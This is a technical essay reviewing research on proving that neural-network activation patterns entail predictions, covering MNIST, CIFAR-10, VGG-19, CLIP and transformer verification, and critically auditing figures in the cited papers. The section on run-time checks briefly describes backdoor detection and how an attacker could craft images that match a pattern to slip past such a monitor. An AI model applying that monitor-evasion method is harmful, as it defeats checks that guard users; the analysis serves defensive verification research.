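The same 2019 paper reports 22 closed patterns for a very small MNIST network, with ten layers of ten neurons. The method that produced them calls the solver at every step, so each pattern comes with a proof. The pattern with the largest coverage, for the digit 6, fixes the first layer and one neuron of the second, and covers 3,904 of the 60,000 training images. Half of the 22 patterns cover fewer than 20 images each, and two cover a single image.

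The paper also lists eight layer patterns for this network. Two of them have implausibly high support, with 19,962 images for the digit 0 and 18,735 for the digit 1. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. If these patterns entailed their predictions, the network would label nearly two thirds of the training set as 0 or 1. Either the counts are wrong or the patterns do not entail the predictions.

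*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* has a much stronger result. Geng and colleagues used two MNIST networks from the 2021 verification competition, with four and six layers of 256 neurons, and ran Marabou with a ten-minute limit. They built the class pattern for the digit 1 at an agreement threshold of δ = 0.99. Marabou proved that no input in the entire input space follows this pattern and is classified as any of the other nine digits. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern.

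The abstract presents this as "recalling 84% of the data on MNIST", but the figure is for one digit. The 959 images are less than 10% of the test set. Geng and colleagues also counted how many images follow the δ = 0.99 patterns for the other digits, and every share is lower:

| Digit | Test images | Images that follow the pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 775 | 79.1% |
| 1 | 1,135 | 959 | 84.5% |
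| 2 | 1,032 | 792 | 76.7% |
| 3 | 1,010 | 787 | 77.9% |
| 4 | 982 | 766 | 78.0% |
| 5 | 892 | 677 | 75.9% |
| 6 | 958 | 726 | 75.8% |
| 7 | 1,028 | 809 | 78.7% |
| 8 | 974 | 696 | 71.5% |
| 9 | 1,009 | 828 | 82.1% |

These shares can be counted without a verifier, and they don't show that the patterns entail their digits. Most of the patterns on the four-layer network have no published proof. *Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, uses the same network and threshold. Its main experiment covers only the digits 0, 1 and 4 because verification failed or timed out for the other seven. The success with the digit 1 partly replicates the original result, though by largely the same group.

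Geng and colleagues suggest that the proved pattern could serve, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. This goes too far, since 176 test images of a 1 do not follow the pattern, while at least one image labelled 7 does. (Their count for this pattern, however, has no images of other digits. The image and the count may come from different networks.)

### Can one input follow two digits' patterns?

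At δ = 1, where every training image of a digit follows its pattern, Geng and colleagues constructed such an input for every pair of digits. The patterns are therefore so coarse that at most one of the ten can guarantee the prediction over the whole input space.

At δ = 0.99 the result reverses, and non-ambiguity holds for all 45 pairs. Some pairs needed no solver because the two patterns require opposite states of the same neuron, and Marabou proved the rest.

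At δ = 0.99, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images follow their own digit's pattern, and there are 24 matches with another digit's pattern. If the counts and the proofs concern the same network, this result means that no image follows more than one pattern. In that case, 7,839 images follow exactly one pattern, which is the right one for 99.7% of them, and the other 2,161 follow none.

### Adding a pattern to a ball

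Where a pattern isn't robust on its own, Geng and colleagues considered only inputs that both follow the digit's pattern and lie within a given distance of an image. They took seven pairs of an MNIST image and a radius from the 2021 competition, each with a known adversarial example, and asked whether any input that meets both conditions gets another label.

With the δ = 1 patterns and a radius of 0.05, Marabou could exclude all nine other digits for only one of the seven images. With the δ = 0.99 patterns, it could do so for all seven at the same radius and for six at a radius of 0.3. Geng and colleagues call the 0.3 radius an order of magnitude larger than before, although it is only six times the competition's largest MNIST radius.

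The known adversarial examples still lie inside the balls and still get the wrong label. The proof excludes them because they do not follow the pattern, so the network is no more robust than before. If the network is the one on which the pattern for the digit 1 is already proved for every input, the result for the two images of a 1 holds at any radius.

A counterexample inside a ball also refutes the property for the whole input space. At δ = 1, Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern for 0, 1, 7 or 9 but that the network classifies as another digit. At δ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.3, it found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but that the network labels 4. So the class pattern for 9 on the four-layer network does not entail the prediction 9, although 82% of the test images of a 9 follow it.

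### Mixed results on colour photographs

On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs and raised the time limit to 30 minutes. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. No class pattern exists at δ = 1 for this network, so they used lower thresholds. They again chose seven images with known adversarial examples, but this time they followed the competition's rules and tested each image against only one of the nine other classes.

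Each cell of the table gives the number of proofs, counterexamples and timeouts, in that order.

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4, 2, 1 | 5, 2, 0 | 6, 1, 0 |
| 0.024 | 2, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 2 | 5, 2, 0 |
| 0.12 | 0, 6, 1 | 2, 5, 0 | 3, 4, 0 |

Lower thresholds help at every radius, as expected. One image has a counterexample in all nine settings. The solver timed out on two images at a radius of 0.024, although it proved both at 0.12 with the same pattern. The smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so the two statements that timed out are also true, and the middle cell could read 4, 3, 0.

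The claim that patterns extend the verifiable bound tenfold on CIFAR-10 rests on the three proofs at a radius of 0.12. These are much weaker than the MNIST result, because each excludes only one rival class and the pattern may be so specific that few images follow it. On MNIST, lowering the threshold to 0.90 reduced coverage to 8% of the test images. Geng and colleagues also point out that a ball ten times as wide has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. But the proof covers only the part of the ball that follows the pattern.

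### Smaller patterns with higher coverage

Freeing unnecessary neurons can greatly increase coverage. In the 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues started from the δ = 0.99 class patterns on the four-layer MNIST network, which has 1,024 hidden neurons. They applied Coarsen, which frees one neuron at a time, and StochCoarsen, which frees random batches.

| Digit | Method | Neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test coverage |
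|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | class pattern | 751 | – | 80.51% |
| 0 | StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| 0 | Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| 1 | class pattern | 745 | – | 85.11% |
| 1 | StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.68% |
| 1 | Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.59% |
| 4 | class pattern | 712 | – | 80.24% |
| 4 | StochCoarsen | 562 | 25 | 93.64% |
| 4 | Coarsen | 506 | 712 | 97.45% |

For the digit 0, StochCoarsen achieved about two thirds of the gain in coverage with less than a twentieth of the calls. Even the smallest patterns still fix nearly half of the network. The neurons that remain are mainly in the third and fourth layers. (This version of the paper gives a limit of ten minutes per verifier call and the later version gives five, but the pattern sizes are the same.)

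Coarsen's patterns cover about as many test images as the δ = 1 patterns in the earlier paper (968 and 967 for the digit 0). But the δ = 1 patterns for 0 and 1 have known counterexamples, while Coarsen's passed verification. The agreement threshold adds or drops neurons according to how consistent they are on the training data, which is a poor guide to whether they are necessary for the proof. By calling the verifier, Coarsen could free many consistent neurons and keep the ones that exclude counterexamples.

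Coverage this high is close to the maximum. The network classifies every image that follows a robust pattern for the digit 0 as a 0, so the pattern cannot cover an image of a 0 that the network misclassifies.

A second experiment, on a breast-cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and 95.61% test accuracy, came even closer to that limit. At δ = 0.95, the class patterns for the two labels fixed 102 and 93 of the 128 neurons, and Coarsen reduced those counts to 31 and 32. Test coverage rose from 81.40% to 95.35% for one label and from 80.28% to 94.37% for the other.

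These percentages match a test set of 114 cases, 43 with one label and 71 with the other. Coverage would then rise from 35 to 41 cases for the first label and from 57 to 67 for the second. The two final patterns together would cover 108 cases, and the network would classify 109 correctly. If the patterns are robust over the whole input space, they cover all but one of the correctly classified test cases.

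Geng and colleagues also estimated how much Coarsen enlarged the regions. They started from a training input near the middle of each region, moved along each coordinate separately until the pattern no longer held, and multiplied the resulting ranges together. By this measure, the two breast-cancer regions grew by factors of about 58,000 and 3,000, and the MNIST regions by a factor of about 10⁸.

Such ratios can be large even when each input's range grows slightly, because they multiply the growth over all the inputs. With 784 pixels, a factor of 10⁸ requires each range to grow by only about 2.4% on average. For the breast-cancer data, which has 30 inputs, the two factors correspond to ranges about 44% and 31% wider. The box also only roughly approximates the region, since its corners may not follow the pattern.

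### Which inputs do the smaller patterns' proofs cover?

In the 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues accept two kinds of proof, one for the whole input space and one for only the part of a ball that follows the pattern. They don't specify which kind they used in the experiments, but several details suggest the whole space. They give no radius or reference image with the results, and they describe the coverage figures as the share of unseen test data that the patterns can verify, which would not follow from a proof about one ball. They also dropped seven digits because verification failed or timed out, even though a small enough ball would have made the property true for any of them.

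If this reading is right, the three smallest MNIST patterns together cover 3,044 of the 10,000 test images (30%), more than three times the 959 covered by the original proof for the digit 1. If the proofs apply only within balls, the coverage figures count all images that follow the patterns, some of which may have no guaranteed prediction.

An appendix also gives results for the seven remaining digits, although the main text says that their class patterns failed or timed out. Most of these results are exact copies of those for 0, 1 and 4. For example, the appendix lists a test coverage of 98.78% for Coarsen's patterns for both 0 and 2. That figure is impossible for 2, which has 1,032 test images, because covering 1,019 of them gives 98.74% and covering 1,020 gives 98.84%. The appendix is therefore not evidence that patterns were proved for these seven digits.

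Another error concerns OptAdvPrune, which uses adversarial examples to choose which neurons to free. It only frees neurons, so it cannot lower coverage. Yet for the digit 0, its reported test coverage is 71.32%, down from 80.51% for the class pattern it started with, and the figures for the digit 1 show a similar drop. At least one figure in each pair must be wrong. On the breast-cancer network, the later version's text reports that the method finds 43 and 39 neurons, but its table lists 61 and 54. The earlier version reports 43 and 39 for a different method, Gradient_Search.

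Despite these errors, the main results for 0, 1 and 4 may still be true. Their coverage figures correspond to whole numbers of images for the class patterns and for Coarsen. But the errors are a good reason for an independent rerun before relying on the exact sizes and percentages.

### Proofs within recorded ranges

The Prophecy tool first tries to prove a rule only for inputs and layer values within the ranges seen in the supporting data. Gopinath and colleagues give two examples from a convolutional MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons.

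The first is a rule for the digit 5 on the ten-neuron layer, and 4,332 training images follow it. Marabou proved it in 15 seconds on the tool's first attempt, so the tool did not have to narrow the ranges to a single data point. On held-out data, the rule covered 78% of the 5s that the network classified correctly.

Most of this result almost certainly follows from the rule itself. The ten-neuron layer is the last one and has one neuron per digit, so its values are almost certainly the network's scores. The rule sets numerical thresholds for these values instead of specifying which neurons are active or inactive. It requires the value for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and limits the values for eight of the other nine digits to less than 1,800. If these values are the scores, 5 beats those eight digits whatever the network's weights. The solver then only has to rule out 9, whose value can be as high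 as 2,664 under the rule.

The second example is a better test because it is a true activation pattern on the layer before the scores. It fixes 15 of the 32 neurons and is meant to guarantee the digit 2. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that no input within the recorded ranges both follows the pattern and gets a label from 4 to 9. The queries for labels 0, 1 and 3 timed out.

Only one set of weights lies between the 32 neurons and the scores, so comparing two scores over the recorded ranges of those neurons would be quick. The three timeouts suggest that this comparison was not enough to prove the property, and that the solver also had to work out which combinations of neuron values the convolutional layers can produce. Even a complete proof would have applied to at most 18% of the held-out images of a 2 that the network classifies correctly, because the pattern covers only that share and some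 of those images may fall outside the recorded ranges.

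## Smooth activations, transformers and large models

The proofs described so far all concern small ReLU networks. Language models are far larger, usually have smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and contain attention layers. Each difference creates a separate problem for activation patterns.

### Neurons with no exact inactive state

GELU is a common activation function in transformers, the networks behind language models. Its formula is GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Far from zero it is almost the same as ReLU, with GELU(3) = 2.996 and GELU(−3) = −0.004. Closer to zero it is curved, with a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75. A neuron with a negative pre-activation therefore still passes on a small value that varies with the input.

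These small values can break a property that holds for ReLUs. In the small network, {N21 active} entails class 1. Suppose we replace every ReLU with a GELU and keep the same weights. On the input (−1.4, 0.5), N11 is −0.055 and N12 is −0.166. The second-layer pre-activations are then z21 = 0.006 and z22 = 0.011. N21's pre-activation is above zero, but N22's is higher, so the network predicts class 2.

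Setting the threshold slightly above zero restores the property, so that z21 > 0.01 entails class 1. To see why, suppose z21 is positive and the network does not predict class 1.

1. GELU increases for positive z and is never positive for other z, so z22 must be at least z21.
2. Written out, z22 ≥ z21 means N11 ≤ 0.3·N12.
3. Then z21 = 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12 ≤ −0.05·N12.
4. N12 is never below −0.17, so z21 is at most 0.0085.

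Some sign patterns are still sufficient without a threshold, depending on the weights. For example, if z11 > 0 and z12 ≤ 0, then N11 is positive and N12 is zero or slightly negative, so z21 is still positive and z22 is still negative.

Prophecy's threshold rules already take this form, and two thresholds on one neuron give an interval. With GELU, it is safer to constrain the pre-activation than the output, because two quite different pre-activations can give the same output. For example, z = −0.25 and z = −1.5 both give about −0.10. The query language of Roy and colleagues can express either kind of condition, and their example of a hidden constraint is a threshold of 0.5.

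### What thresholds cost

Fixing a ReLU's state makes the neuron linear, but a GELU neuron is still curved when its input is restricted to an interval. Between z = 0 and z = 1, the straight line joining the ends of the curve is off by 0.075 at the midpoint. Halving the interval to between 0 and 0.5 reduces the midpoint error to 0.023. Further splitting keeps shrinking the error but never eliminates it. A verifier can still prove a property despite a small error if the property holds with some margin, and Zhou and colleagues note that branch-and-bound has also worked on networks without ReLUs.

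Smooth activations also lack a natural threshold like zero, where ReLU changes behaviour. Prophecy takes its thresholds from a decision tree, so they depend on the data. A search can still start from a proved pattern and loosen it step by step, because widening an interval admits more inputs, just as freeing a neuron does. But there may be no widest interval that works. On the GELU network, "z21 ≥ t" entails class 1 for every t above roughly 0.0085 but fails at that limit, so any threshold that works can be lowered slightly and still work.

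With smooth activations, a threshold on a first-layer pre-activation is still a linear inequality on the input, but a threshold on a later-layer pre-activation generally has a curved boundary in input space. The inputs that follow a closed pattern therefore need not form a convex region.

SwiGLU, which many recent language models use, is harder still. Each unit computes two weighted sums, g and v, and outputs g·σ(g)·v, where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). With g = 2, the output is about 5.3 if v = 3 and about −5.3 if v = −3, so a condition on g alone doesn't even determine the output's sign. Constraining the signs of both sums does, but the output is still a product of two quantities that vary with the input.

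### Attention, normalisation and token positions

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token's position. Attention layers move information between positions. For each pair of positions, the layer multiplies two vectors to get a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors.

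All three sets of vectors depend on the input, so attention contains products of varying quantities as well as exponentials. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the products and the softmax as the reasons transformers are harder to verify than feed-forward networks. Activation patterns remove neither difficulty, because even in a transformer with ReLU neurons, the attention weights can still vary when the state of every neuron is fixed.

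Verifiers can bound the softmax instead. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact bound on the softmax-weighted average of the values when each score is known to lie in some interval. Suppose three positions have values 3, 1 and 0, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Bounding each weight separately gives an upper bound of 2.30 on the average, but the true maximum is 1.94, reached when the first score is 1 and the others are 0. Raising a score always pulls the average towards that position's value, so the maximum occurs when the positions with high values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. The verifier only has to find the cut-off between high and low values, and with n positions there are about n cut-offs to try.

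No method can do better using only the score intervals, but this one does not account for how the scores vary together or with the values being averaged. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested it on attention models for small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Layer normalisation adds another nonlinearity. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). Batch normalisation uses constants that stay fixed after training, so it is linear when the trained network runs. The vision-transformer benchmark in the verification competition uses batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation.

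A pattern for a transformer must also state which token positions it applies to. The feed-forward layers use the same weights at every position, so each neuron has one value per token, and "this neuron is active" is incomplete. The pattern could refer to the last position, where a language model predicts the next token, to every position, or to at least one. Requiring the state at a fixed position is simplest for a verifier, but adding a word at the start of a text shifts all the later tokens. Arrays in VNN-LIB 2.0 have fixed shapes, so each query covers inputs of only one length.

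### VGG-19: patterns too large to prove

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues also apply their methods to VGG-19, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They look for patterns among the 8,192 neurons in its two fully connected hidden layers. These neurons are ReLUs, so the only obstacle to verifying the patterns is the network's size. They say that verification is impractical with current tools, so they run OptAdvPrune without its final call to the verifier, which produces candidate patterns that remain unproved.

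Each pattern covers about 40% of its class's training images, and none of the adversarial examples tried follows the pattern. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the class pattern excluded an adversarial example used to select neurons, OptAdvPrune always keeps that example excluded. Only examples from new attacks test whether the pruned pattern excludes adversarial examples.

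The other evidence is visual. Grad-CAM uses gradients to make a heat map of the image regions that raise a class's score. Geng and colleagues modify it to show what the selected neurons respond to. They report that the maps highlight meaningful features, and regard this as strong evidence that the neurons may explain the network's robustness.

Heat maps can show that the selected neurons respond to the object and not the background, but they cannot show that the neurons' states guarantee the prediction. The inference from "interpretable" to "robust" relies on other studies that found the two to be related. Every neuron in the first fully connected layer receives the same convolutional features as input, so a random selection of the same size might produce similar maps. The maps would support the selection only to the extent that they look better than maps from a random one.

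### CLIP: rules that perform no better than chance

Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to find rules that predict whether CLIP is right. CLIP chose the right caption for 98.12% of 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks. For all 97 or so failures and 400 of the successes, they recorded the values entering the feed-forward part of the 18th layer. CLIP cuts each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and adds one extra position, which makes 257 positions with 1,024 values each, or 263,168 values per image.

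The rules are thresholds on these values, each tied to a position. The first condition in both rules concerns value number 139,445. If the software numbered the values position by position, as is usual, this is dimension 181 of the patch in the ninth row and eighth column, near the centre of the image. The rule for correct answers also constrains dimension 181 in the sixth row and sixth column. Moving the car by 14 pixels, the width of a patch, would shift its parts to positions that the rule does not constrain.

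Both rules made no errors on the training images. On the test images they did much worse:

| Rule predicts that CLIP is | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| incorrect | 36.36% | 8.16% |

Precision is the share of flagged images for which the rule is right, and recall is the share of relevant images that it flags. The percentages match a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly and 49 incorrectly. The first rule would then have flagged 103 images, 69 of which CLIP classified correctly. CLIP was right on 67.1% of the whole test set, so picking images at random would have done equally well. The second rule would have flagged 11 images, 4 of which CLIP got wrong, and chance would give 3 or 4.

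The numbers don't support Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour. With 263,168 values to choose from and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by coincidence. The test set also contained far more failures than would occur in normal use. At CLIP's real error rate of under 2%, only about 2% of the second rule's warnings would be right.

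### Patterns as run-time checks

Unproved patterns can still be useful as warnings. Prophecy's `monitor` command compares each new input with the rules and labels the network's answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. AntidoteRT, a related tool, uses patterns learned from clean and poisoned inputs to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted through the training data.

A proof would add little for this purpose. At run time the user can already see the network's prediction and wants to know whether it is right, which no proof about the network alone can establish. The value of a run-time check therefore depends on its measured error rates.

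One of Prophecy's rules for an MNIST network uses thresholds on a 32-neuron layer to predict that the network has misclassified an image. On held-out data, 80% of its warnings were right, but it caught only 30% of the mistakes. A check can instead raise a warning whenever an image does not follow the pattern for its predicted class. This catches more errors but raises more false alarms. With the VGG-19 patterns, about 60% of the training images in each class would trigger a warning.

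An attacker who knows the pattern is harder to defend against. Standard attacks only try to change the label, but this attacker would look for an image that gets the wrong label and also follows that label's pattern, for example by adding a penalty to the attack for every neuron in the wrong state. A proof does not rule out such images. The MNIST image of a 7 that follows the proved pattern for 1 is an example. Catching ordinary adversarial examples is therefore poor evidence that a check would catch attacks designed to match the pattern.

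### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19 with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about it. Its results on four of the benchmarks show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
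|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsettled. But the problems are not equally hard, because some of the VGG-16 statements allow only a single pixel to change, while the transformer benchmark lets every pixel change by 1/255 and leaves out images that a simple method could verify. A pattern on VGG-19 is much harder to prove than the competition's VGG-16 statements. Those statements start from one image and allow limited changes, so the verifier can determine from the start whether many neurons are active. A pattern on the last hidden layers can cover any kind of image and does not fix the state of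 any convolutional neuron.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These proofs may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers removed most images with known adversarial examples and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the main track, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. The 2026 competition ranked 13, but the largest network, VGG-16, has been a benchmark since 2022. Progress could speed up if AI does more of the engineering. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 problems, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

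*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verification method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The aim is to show that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, too many to analyse in full, so the method tracks a limited number of leading candidates closely and uses a cruder bound for the rest. At one setting, the method certified two samples, but an attack then changed their predictions. The paper calls this a soundness violation, so certificates at that setting are not proofs.

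The changes were also tiny, at 0.0005 and 0.001 for the two failures. The vectors for different tokens are normally much further apart, so a region of this size is unlikely to contain any text other than the original. The same weakness led Geng and colleagues to replace balls around images with activation patterns.

Current language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 method for large GPT models, so verifiers may already be able to handle models larger than GPT-2. But at any model size, a pattern property would still be much harder to verify if it weren't limited to a small region around one input.

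One way around the limit is to verify only a small network attached to a large one. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 ReLUs decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The task was to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. The proofs cover only the classifier. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

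## Does a sufficient pattern explain the prediction?

A proof that a pattern entails class c shows that the network predicts c on every input that follows the pattern. Some researchers also treat the pattern as the reason for the prediction. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues wrote that such a pattern can serve as a "formal explanation" of the output, and they used the phrase again six years later in *Prophecy*. Geng and colleagues wrote that their proved pattern for the digit 1 is, to some extent, a "candidate machine-checkable definition" of that digit in MNIST.

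### The argument from entailment to explanation

Neither group sets the argument out step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. The pattern describes the network's own internal state while it computes the prediction.
2. Every input that puts the network in that state gets class c.
3. The pattern has no spare neurons. Free any one of them, and some input that follows the pattern no longer gets class c.
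4. So the pattern is the network's reason for predicting c.

Gopinath and colleagues argue that a sufficient pattern explains the prediction, by analogy with ordinary software. Each if-statement in a program has two branches, and the branches taken during a run together define a condition on the input. If a loan program rejects every applicant who reaches the branch "income below 20,000", a programmer who finds that branch has found the reason for the rejection. A ReLU also has two branches, so an activation pattern likewise defines a condition on the input. Gopinath and colleagues contrast their patterns with the usual heat maps, which score the importance of each pixel in one image and give no guarantee about other images.

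Steps 1 and 2 hold for any proved pattern that at least one input follows. Step 3 holds for minimal patterns, although published patterns may contain unnecessary neurons that Coarsen kept only because the verifier timed out. The move to step 4 is weak because some patterns meet all three conditions and still explain very little.

### Patterns that restate the prediction

In the small network, the margin between the scores is 2·N21 whenever N21 is active, and N21 is active on exactly the inputs where class 1 wins. Explaining a class 1 prediction by N21 being active is therefore close to saying that the network predicted class 1 because class 1 had the higher score.

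We can build a pattern like this into any two-class network with scores s1 and s2. We add a layer with two neurons, P = ReLU(s1 − s2) and Q = ReLU(s2 − s1), and use P − Q and Q − P as the new scores. Every prediction stays the same, because P − Q equals s1 − s2. The pattern {P active} entails class 1. It fixes a single neuron, covers every input that gets class 1, and is minimal unless the network always predicts class 1. No pattern in the original layers could do better on size or coverage, yet this one gives no information about how the network computed s1 and s2.

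One natural response is to look at earlier layers, and Gopinath and colleagues warn against choosing a layer too close to the output. But they leave the exact choice to the application, and in *Prophecy* they typically use fully connected layers near the end of the network, on the grounds that these hold the logic relevant to the decision.

The amount of the network that the proof uses is a better guide to how much a pattern explains than the layer's number. The output weights alone prove that {N21 active, N22 inactive} entails class 1, so this pattern explains only the last step. The proof for {N11 active, N12 inactive} also uses the second layer's weights. It shows that the network predicts class 1 whenever x1 is greater than x2 and their sum is zero or less, which the scores do not show.

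### More than one minimal pattern

The input (1, −1) follows two minimal patterns for class 1, {N21 active} and {N11 active, N12 inactive}, which have no neuron in common, although step 4 refers to *the* reason. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that several minimal patterns may exist and say that any one of them will do. That is right for verification, since any of them gives a guarantee, but awkward for explanation, since the reason given then depends on the order in which Coarsen happens to test the neurons.

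One could answer that a prediction can have several sufficient reasons, as a theorem can have several proofs, and that the full explanation is the list of them all. That list might be very long. No minimal pattern contains another, so by Sperner's theorem a pattern of 751 neurons can contain at most about 10²²⁴ minimal patterns. The real number may be far smaller, but finding even one minimal pattern of this size took hundreds of verifier calls.

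Finding the neurons that all the minimal patterns share would take less computation. The test frees one neuron in a proved pattern and keeps the rest fixed. If the property still holds, the remaining pattern contains a minimal pattern without that neuron. If the property fails, then by monotonicity no part of the pattern entails it without that neuron. One verifier call per neuron, in any order, therefore finds the whole shared core. For the signature of (1, −1), the core is empty because the property still holds when any single neuron is freed. On a trained network, a large core would be a better candidate for "the reason" than whichever pattern Coarsen returns, although the core might not entail the class by itself.

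### Inputs that get the class without the pattern

The input (1, 0) gets class 1 even though N12 is active, so class 1 does not require N12 to be inactive. The minimality of {N11 active, N12 inactive} implies only that if the condition on N12 is dropped, some input that meets the remaining condition gets a different class, as (4, 3) does. In everyday speech, "because" often suggests that the outcome would otherwise have been different, which an entailment does not establish. Whether switching a neuron would change a given prediction is a causal question, and answering it requires intervening on the network.

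The proof also does not explain the network's predictions for the 176 MNIST test images of a 1 that do not follow the proved pattern. The network presumably labels most of them 1 too.

This may not matter for explaining a single prediction. A short circuit can explain one house fire even if most fires start in other ways. This defends the claim that Gopinath and colleagues make, but a definition of the digit 1 has to cover every image of a 1. Geng and colleagues accept this in their later paper, where a pattern would "ideally" cover all data from a class to count as a definition. The pattern from Coarsen comes closer to that standard, covering 98.59% of the test images of a 1.

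A pattern that is both sufficient and necessary would avoid the problem. In the small network, {N21 active} is such a pattern, and it is also the one that restates the prediction. Any such pattern holds for exactly the inputs that get the class, so how interesting it is depends on which layer it is in. One would expect to find one just before the output, but finding one in the first hidden layer of a deep network would be a discovery, because those neurons' states alone would already determine whether the input gets that class.

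### Hundreds of neurons

Gopinath and colleagues concede that their properties are useful explanations "only if they are themselves understandable". A list of 480 neurons, each marked active or inactive, does not meet that condition. Geng and colleagues hope people will one day decode patterns into readable programs, but they leave this to future work. Minimal patterns would be easier to decode than the 751-neuron originals.

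The 2019 paper addresses this by translating the pattern back into conditions on the input. For a closed pattern, a linear program can find the box with the widest total range that fits inside the region, giving a lower and an upper limit for each input. Gopinath and colleagues computed such boxes for the collision-avoidance network and showed them to domain experts. Some boxes came from patterns the solver had failed to prove within 12 hours, so not all of them carry a guarantee.

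Gopinath and colleagues also computed minimal assignments, starting from one input that follows the pattern and freeing its values one at a time, as long as the remaining values still guarantee the pattern. They applied this method to a second-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" that 51,704 recorded inputs follow. Three values were enough: the distance, the position of the other aircraft (directly behind the drone) and its heading (almost opposite to the drone's). The two speeds were irrelevant, which makes sense because the aircraft are flying apart. The experts confirmed this as a valid and novel property of the network.

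This is a far better explanation than a list of neurons, but it may have a gap. The paper describes a proof for only one layer pattern, which is in the fifth layer. If nobody proved that the second-layer pattern entails the advice, the three values guarantee only the pattern. The method also benefits from the network having only five inputs. For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues display each box as two images, one with every pixel at its lowest permitted value and one with every pixel at its highest. The developer then has to work out which features of the images mattered.

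### What on/off states leave out

The inputs (1, −1) and (0.001, −0.001) both follow the pattern {N11 active, N12 inactive}, but their margins are 2 and 0.002, so the pattern does not distinguish a clear win from a narrow one. This does not matter if the question is only which class wins. The proof covers every magnitude that the pattern allows, so the magnitudes make no difference to the class when the pattern holds, and leaving them out makes the explanation better.

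In other cases the magnitudes decide the class. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) give the same states in the first layer but get different classes. In the one-neuron network with N = ReLU(x) and the scores N and 1, no pattern entails class 1. Geng and colleagues admit that their states "may be too coarse", because every positive value counts as the same state. In the earlier paper, they suggested three states instead of two, with a second boundary at 1. In the one-neuron network, "N is above 1" would then entail class 1.

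Prophecy goes further and allows any threshold, which makes it easier for a rule to restate the prediction. Its proved rule for the digit 5 almost certainly restates the prediction for eight of the nine other digits.

### A proved prediction can be wrong

A pattern property implies that the network predicts c, but that prediction can be wrong. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath and colleagues learn some rules from images that the network classifies correctly, but the solver then checks only the predicted label and has no access to the true one.

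For any misclassified image, there is a condition that provably guarantees the mistake. It combines the image's activation signature with the inequalities under which the network outputs the wrong class. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network classified as a 2, extracted a closed pattern from it, and computed a box inside the region of inputs that satisfy the pattern. They could then draw many more images with the same error from the box. They suggest that developers could study these images to find the cause and retrain the network on them. That a pattern can guarantee a mistake is an objection to calling it a definition of a digit, but not to using it to explain a prediction, because a good explanation has to work for mistakes too.

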